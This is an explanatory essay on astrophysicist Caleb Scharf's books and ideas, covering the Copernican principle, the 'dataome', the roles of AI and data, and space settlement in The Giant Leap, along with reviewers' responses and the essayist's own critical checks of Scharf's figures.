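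The second premise is that our surroundings are nonetheless somewhat unusual. Scharf (2014), in *Is Earth's Life Unique in the Universe?*, notes that most stars are smaller than the Sun, and that our planets have rounder and more widely spaced orbits than those in most known systems. At least 60 percent of systems have a super-Earth, a planet a few times more massive than Earth, and ours does not. Some of the contrast may come from the surveys, which most easily find large planets close to their stars, so the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim than "somewhat unusual".

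Some scientists go further and point out that life seems to depend on finely balanced laws of physics. If gravity were a little weaker, for example, all stars might be small red ones that make few heavy elements. The anthropic principle starts from this observation. Its weak form holds that we should expect to see conditions that allow life, because otherwise we would not be here to see them.

The third premise is that one example of life tells us little about how common life is. In his 2013 Nautilus essay *Goodbye Copernicus, Hello Universe*, Scharf introduces the statistics with a gardener who has never seen a seed. The gardener starts with even odds that a seed will sprout and raises the estimate with each success, to 67 percent after two sprouts, 75 percent after three and about 99 percent after a hundred. (The standard formula gives each of these figures one seed earlier.) This is Bayesian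 reasoning, which starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence comes in.

Life on Earth is weaker evidence than a sprouting seed, because we could not have found ourselves on a lifeless planet. Suppose life begins either on half of all Earth-like planets or on one in a billion, and we consider both equally likely. If we picked one of these planets at random and found life there, that would favour the first possibility by 500 million to one. But we did not pick Earth at random. As long as the universe is big enough to have life somewhere in either case, anyone asking the question will find life on their own planet, so the odds stay even. Life on a second, randomly chosen planet would shift them to 500 million to one if it had started independently. Life on Mars might not count, because rocks have travelled between Mars and Earth and could have carried microbes.

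In 2011, David Spiegel, Scharf's co-author on *Habitable Climates*, and Edwin Turner examined whether life's early start on Earth shows that life starts easily. They found that the answer depends mostly on what one assumes at the start. Intelligent life appeared about 3.8 billion years after the first microbes, and if it usually takes that long, only planets where life began early will have observers. Even a fairly optimistic model allowed life to begin on a planet as rarely as once in 100 billion years. A single independent example of life elsewhere would raise the probable rate at least tenfold, to more than once every billion years.

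*Noonday argument*, a later paper on this kind of reasoning, also argues that we cannot use the Copernican principle to draw conclusions about other civilisations from our own existence.

Scharf takes a position between the Copernican and anthropic principles. He proposes a "cosmo-chaotic principle", which holds that life always exists near the border between order and chaos. A planet's orbit and climate, for example, should vary somewhat, but not so much that they constantly overwhelm living things. On this view, suitable places are fewer than a strict Copernican would expect, but life need not be unique. Scharf hopes the principle can eventually identify where life should occur and how often.

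It is hard to see how to test this principle, because almost any moderate condition lies between two extremes and Scharf describes the borders only in general terms. He also bases it on life on Earth, after arguing that this single example tells us little.

The science journalist John Horgan made the strongest objection among the reviewers. He loved the book, but he doubted its closing claim that we are "on the cusp of knowing" whether we are unusual. In Scientific American's *Are Scientists on the Cusp of Knowing How Weird We Are?*, he argued that nobody can work out a probability from one universe and one history of life, and that scientists therefore choose their answers partly for philosophical or emotional reasons.

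Scharf agrees with Horgan about the statistics, but they disagree about how soon more evidence will arrive. Horgan seems to have been right to be cautious. In 2013 Scharf thought the James Webb Space Telescope might show within ten years whether nearby rocky planets have chemical signs of life. The telescope did not launch until December 2021, and the ten years passed without a confirmed detection. Scharf also conceded, in a talk at Horgan's university, that astronomers may never see such planets well enough to be certain.

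Other reviewers were divided over the philosophy. Popular Science Books' *The Copernicus Complex* (2014) praised the book's account of how the solar system formed but complained that philosophising had replaced storytelling. The physicist Chad Orzel, in *The Copernicus Complex by Caleb Scharf*, found the book largely free of vague philosophising. Davis (2015), in *Unique, but not exceptional*, had worried about a "wishy-washy" ending but was pleased with Scharf's conclusion that we are "special but not significant". Foust, in *The Copernicus Complex*, thought Scharf was wise to admit that we do not know the answer.

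### *The Zoomable Universe* and the Sagan Medal

*The Zoomable Universe*, published in October 2017 with illustrations by Ron Miller, has a simpler plan, which is to start at the edge of the observable universe and zoom in. It begins at a scale of 10²⁷ metres, or about 93 billion light-years, and ends at 10⁻³⁵ metres, where known physics breaks down (FSG, *The Zoomable Universe*, 2017). Along the way it passes through galaxies, stars, planets, living things and the inside of the atom. The whole range takes only 62 tenfold steps, and the halfway point is about a tenth of a millimetre, roughly the width of a human hair. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review.

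In 2022 Scharf won the Carl Sagan Medal, which the American Astronomical Society's Division for Planetary Sciences awards to active planetary scientists for communicating with the public. The division's *2022 Prize Recepients* (2022) praises him for "stimulating insightful and balanced public conversation" about current research. The citation mentions his Scientific American articles, textbook, popular books, work on Nautilus' editorial board, and contributions to films and television.

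## Two later books on data, machines and spaceflight as parts of life

In his two most recent books, Scharf argues that human technology is part of the history of life. *The Ascent of Information* (2021) is about the data people make and keep, and *The Giant Leap* (2025) is about spaceflight. How convincing they are depends a lot on how broadly the reader is willing to define "life".

### *The Ascent of Information*

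"Dataome" is Scharf's word for all the information humans hold outside their genes, in books, paintings, computer files and the machines that store them. He set out the idea in *The Selfish Dataome*, a 2018 essay in Nautilus whose title alludes to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Dawkins treated organisms as short-lived carriers of genes that can long outlast them. Scharf asked whether people might carry their data in much the same way.

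The idea came partly from a family day out in Stratford-upon-Avon, which Scharf described on the Santa Fe Institute podcast episode *Caleb Scharf on The Ascent of Information*. Shakespeare had been dead for 400 years, but crowds of visitors were still spending time and money because of his plays.

Scharf tried to estimate this. Shakespeare's 37 plays contain 835,997 words, and publishers have produced an estimated two to four billion copies of his works. Lifting a book takes a few joules, and Scharf estimates that people have spent more than 4 trillion joules over the centuries just picking up these copies and putting them down. He compares this to burning several hundred thousand kilograms of coal, although 150,000 would be closer for ordinary coal.

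The total is 1,000 to 2,000 joules per copy, or several hundred lifts, which seems high for a book that mostly sits on a shelf. Even so, the total for all copies, spread over 400 years, is only about 300 watts, roughly what three people use at rest. Making the books takes far more energy. American mills used about 28,000 joules per gram of paper in 2006, so the paper for a 300-gram paperback would take 8.4 million joules, thousands of times what its readers spend lifting it. The example supports Scharf's point much better if one counts the energy used to make the paper.

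Digital data also takes resources, but they are harder to see. In the mid-1960s, American manufacturers made about 200 billion punched cards a year, and scientists had to carry their programs to the computer by hand. Today the resources go into chip factories and power stations. Scharf told the podcast that the digital world already used about as much energy as the bodies of 700 million people. He expected it to need as much electricity within a few decades as the whole world used at the time, unless efficiency improved extraordinarily. Publishers Weekly cites a starker forecast from *The Ascent of Information* (2021), that by 2040 computer chips will need more electricity than the world is expected to produce.

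The 2040 date looks doubtful. At about 100 watts each, 700 million people use 70 gigawatts, while the world generates a little over 3,000 gigawatts of electricity on average. Demand would have to grow more than fortyfold, doubling every three or four years until 2040. But Scharf's argument only requires data to use a lot of energy, which it clearly does.

He next argues that data persists and changes. People copy the works they value, so some spread while most disappear. The survivors take new forms, as Shakespeare's plays did when they became films. Scharf sees this as a kind of natural selection. Even dull records can become valuable. An ancient merchant's clay tablets, which listed what he sold and to whom, now help archaeologists reconstruct lost trade routes. Scharf compares such records to a mutation that has no effect at first but becomes important after a later mutation.

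Data lets each generation build on the last, which Scharf considers a huge evolutionary advantage. But it also takes up attention, and he has noticed that he no longer tries to remember facts or routes that his phone can look up. In the 2018 essay he compared our relationship with data to our relationship with the microbes in our bodies, which need us and help us. He suggested that the runaway growth of nearly useless data might be a sort of cancer, and that people could earn credits for cutting waste.

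Scharf concludes that the dataome is alive and in symbiosis with us. His most speculative suggestion, which he called "pretty crazy stuff", is that humans could become the dataome's mitochondria. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from bacteria that moved into larger cells and lost most of their genes. People might likewise lose skills that machines can handle, and survive because they supply new ideas.

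### Whether data can be alive

In 2018 Scharf was still asking what would follow "if the dataome is a real thing". Scharf (2021), in *My 3 Greatest Revelations*, called it a "genuine alternative living system", and he seems to mean this literally. In an interview with Glasberg (2021), *The Information We Create Has a Life of Its Own*, he granted that the claim "may sound outrageous" but did not retreat from it. The book is more cautious in places. Kirkus Reviews' *The Ascent of Information* quotes a passage in which Scharf doubts whether biology's existing ideas can, or should, describe all of this.

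He bases his case for the literal reading on a definition of life. He told Glasberg that life is, in a sense, "what happens to matter when information takes control", which would make DNA and paper two materials for the same process.

But the usual technical measure of information, which the engineer Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s, is based on how unpredictable a message is and has nothing to do with control. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a toss of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time carries about 0.47 bits on average, whether or not anyone cares about the result. Scharf therefore adds a test of usefulness, and suggests that the most meaningful information for a living thing is whatever improves its chances of continuing to exist. This test works well for a bacterium that senses food, but it is less clear how it would apply to holiday photographs on a hard drive,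 because the photographs do nothing to keep themselves in existence.

A Goodreads reviewer objects that the dataome does not sustain itself as living things do. Needing help does not rule it out as a form of life. Mitochondria cannot live outside cells, and biologists still disagree about whether viruses, which need a cell to copy them, are alive. But a virus carries molecules that get it into a cell and redirect the cell's machinery. A book has no such means, so somebody has to decide to reprint it. Software that keeps people scrolling is a better candidate, although, as Scharf says, people write it to make a living.

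Another objection is that biology already has a name for this. A commenter on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, called the dataome a subset of Dawkins's "extended phenotype", meaning the effects genes have outside the body, such as a beaver's dam. Scharf answered that the dataome is more dynamic, and that a termite nest does not keep growing exponentially. That is only a difference of degree. His observation that data is heritable without being in our genes is a better answer. For example, printers copy a play from an earlier edition, mistakes included, and its readers' DNA doesn't affect the text.

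This brings the dataome close to another of Dawkins's ideas, the meme, a piece of culture that spreads by copying. Memes may well evolve, but that does not make the whole dataome an organism. Natural selection works on variants that compete and leave different numbers of copies. Plays and file formats meet these conditions, but there is only one human dataome, and it has no offspring. Selection can explain why particular data spreads, but not why the dataome as a whole should have interests of its own. The dataome seems more like an ecosystem than an animal, which would still fit Scharf's phrase "living system" but makes the claim much less surprising.

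The idea's practical use is also unclear. Scharf proposed in Scientific American that a dataome's arrival is an "origin event" for a planet, comparable to the origin of life, because it changes how the planet uses energy and can alter its atmosphere. Astronomers looking for technosignatures, or signs of alien technology, would then be looking for alien dataomes. Centauri Dreams liked the question but had trouble seeing what it added to existing search methods.

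Reviewers mostly enjoyed *The Ascent of Information*. Kirkus gave it a starred review and Publishers Weekly called it a "bold new perspective". Library Journal, in an extract on Book Marks, found it fascinating but thought it lacked "a truly unifying argument". Scharf told the Santa Fe podcast that much of his thinking on the subject was "still very simplistic" and that others had done more sophisticated work.

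### Artificial intelligence

Glasberg's article lists AI-generated text as part of the dataome, along with emails, tweets and selfies. Scharf does not see AI as a sharp break with the past. Some futurists expect a technological singularity, when machines improve so quickly that they leave humans behind. He thinks the real singularity happened about 200,000 years ago, when humans began to pass on detailed knowledge outside their bodies.

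He does think AI could speed up the dataome's growth. One way to make a deepfake, a convincing false image or recording, is to train two programs against each other. One produces fakes, the other tries to spot them, and both improve over millions of rounds. Scharf pointed out on the podcast that lies can therefore drive innovation, while using more and more energy. He suspected that machine-learning programs were not original and only assembled complicated correlations. He said this while still at Columbia, about systems much weaker than today's.

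In his Aeon essay *Where do minds belong?* (2016), Scharf had already considered where machine intelligence might lead. Some futurists think advanced aliens are probably machines, which might explain why we have not noticed any. Their messages could be so efficiently coded that they look like noise. Scharf suggests that intelligence may have moved back and forth between biology and machines for aeons. According to the blog post *Where Will Our Intelligence Take Us, or Take Us Over?* (2016), he reasons that a machine civilisation might eventually return to biology if machines cannot match the energy efficiency of brains. However, today's computers still use far more energy than the minimum that Landauer worked out, so machines have a lot of room to improve.

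Since 2023 his statements on AI have mostly been about using it to find life. Scharf, Mayer and Boston (2024), in *Using artificial intelligence to transform astrobiology*, argued that learning systems could help because the search involves many variables at different scales of space and time, often nested inside one another. In his paper for NASA's research planning exercise, Scharf (2025) described two extremes. Scientists might collect enough living organisms to settle the matter directly, or they might have only many related but inconclusive clues that together give a probability that life exists. Machine learning would presumably help most in the second case, which could mean monitoring an entire planet. Scharf warned that astrobiology must evaluate these methods systematically or "risk diminished scientific returns".

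He seems to have said little in public about the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it.

### *The Giant Leap*

Scharf's latest book, published in October 2025, is what he calls a natural history of space exploration. In it, he compares the Dispersal, the possible spread of life and its technology from Earth, to earlier turning points in evolution. He gave two examples in an interview with the astrophysicist Adam Frank for Big Think. Photosynthetic organisms made new chemistry and new sources of energy available when they began to release oxygen, and cells that joined into larger bodies could cooperate and control their internal surroundings. Scharf thinks spaceflight could likewise open new environments, with new pressures on whatever lives there.

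Scharf (2026), in *Space Exploration Speaks to the Core of Who We Are*, explained why this might take life so long. Living things produce little power for their size, and leaving a planet takes a lot of power in a short burst, so no animal could evolve to jump into orbit. Life first had to evolve minds that could work out the laws of motion and build rockets. Scharf therefore counts technology as part of evolution, and dates life's first steps towards other planets to when people such as Isaac Newton began to calculate orbits.

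The comparison is suggestive but may be premature, because spaceflight so far looks more like an early experiment than a completed transition. Oxygen producers and many-celled organisms spread because they reproduced in the conditions they had helped to create. People have launched more than 45,000 objects into orbit since 1957, according to Carnegie Science's *Five ways Caleb Scharf’s "The Giant Leap" might rewire how you think*. But spacecraft do not reproduce, and no human community yet lives in space without supplies from Earth.

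Scharf also argues from the solar system's resources, citing the researcher Michael Mautner's calculation that they could support about 6,000 biospheres like Earth's. With today's population in each, that would mean around 50 trillion people. This number is best read as a ceiling, because it does not account for how many people could afford to reach the materials or would want to live among them.

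Scharf would prefer that few of those people live on planets. He told Scientific American, in *Is Space the Place for Earth’s Next Evolutionary Leap?*, that planets "can be a real pain in the ass". Gravity on Mars is only 38 percent of Earth's, and no building can change that. A habitat in open space can spin so that its floor pushes on the people inside much as the ground does on Earth. A ring about 450 metres across would need to turn twice a minute to match Earth's gravity. Builders could also choose the air, the seasons and the orbit, and add shielding against radiation. Scharf acknowledges that the idea is old. The Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky imagined bagel-shaped space stations in the early twentieth century, and designs for giant rotating cylinders followed in the 1970s.

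His view of Mars follows from this. He accepts that humanity faces existential risks and that some sort of backup makes sense, but does not think this justifies a city on Mars. He writes in the book that settlements deep underground on Earth would probably make more sense if safety is the aim. He also dislikes the "we know best" attitude he hears in Silicon Valley's plans, and expects life on Mars to be "pretty dystopian". He still wants people to explore the planet, because it may hold clues to the origin of life that we cannot get on Earth. He would prefer to cover it with sensors and satellites and have people work very closely with machines.

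The book is most hopeful about how distance might change us. In an excerpt published in Nautilus, *We're Evolving Beyond This Rock Right Now* (2026), Scharf argues that scattered populations would diverge, as species did on the Galápagos Islands, and that life as a whole would be harder to wipe out. He does not expect people to become wiser first. Asked at a lecture whether people would still be greedy in space, he answered "almost certainly", but thought squabbling might matter less where resources are so vast.

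I'm not aware of a good reason to expect that.

Plentiful resources do not prevent conflict if only a few are easy to reach, and a settlement that depends on imported parts would give its suppliers a lot of power. Spreading into space would make life safer only once some settlements could survive without Earth.

Reviewers disagreed about whether the evolutionary framing works. Scharf begins each chapter with a quotation from Charles Darwin's account of his voyage on the *Beagle*, and compares that voyage to space exploration throughout. In a review for Undark, the science journalist Dan Falk enjoyed the historical details but found many of the parallels "a bit forced". He asked, for example, why it matters that the astronomer Édouard Roche published his work on tides 11 years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He thought the comparison did work for timescales. Complex life took more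 than two billion years to flourish on Earth, so Scharf does not find it odd that life needed four billion years to leave the planet.

Publishers Weekly's review of *The Giant Leap* was harsher, calling the book "disappointing" and complaining that Scharf never turns his intriguing details into a coherent whole. Kirkus Reviews (2025) called the book "expertly written" and found the story compelling, but warned that a species that leaves its niche can go extinct. Astronauts on the International Space Station already suffer swollen heads, thin legs and scarring of the heart. The warning probably applies more to the settlers than to humanity as a whole, since most people would stay behind.

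Falk contrasts the book with Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, also from 2025. Becker argues that Earth is our one real home and that people will not build communities elsewhere, "not now, not soon, and maybe not ever". Scharf and Becker agree about how hostile other planets are, but differ over whether engineers can build somewhere better. Nobody has yet tested that with a large rotating habitat.

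Scharf is less certain about the future than the book's title suggests. He calls the Dispersal a possibility and admits that it may be too good to be true. He spoke to Scientific American while on furlough from NASA during a government shutdown, and stressed that he was speaking for himself, not the agency. He was encouraged that the world was approaching one orbital launch a day and had about 10,000 space companies, but said that growth could level off or reverse. In 1968, after Apollo 8 had orbited the Moon, people could easily have predicted passenger flights there and a landing on Mars in the 1970s.
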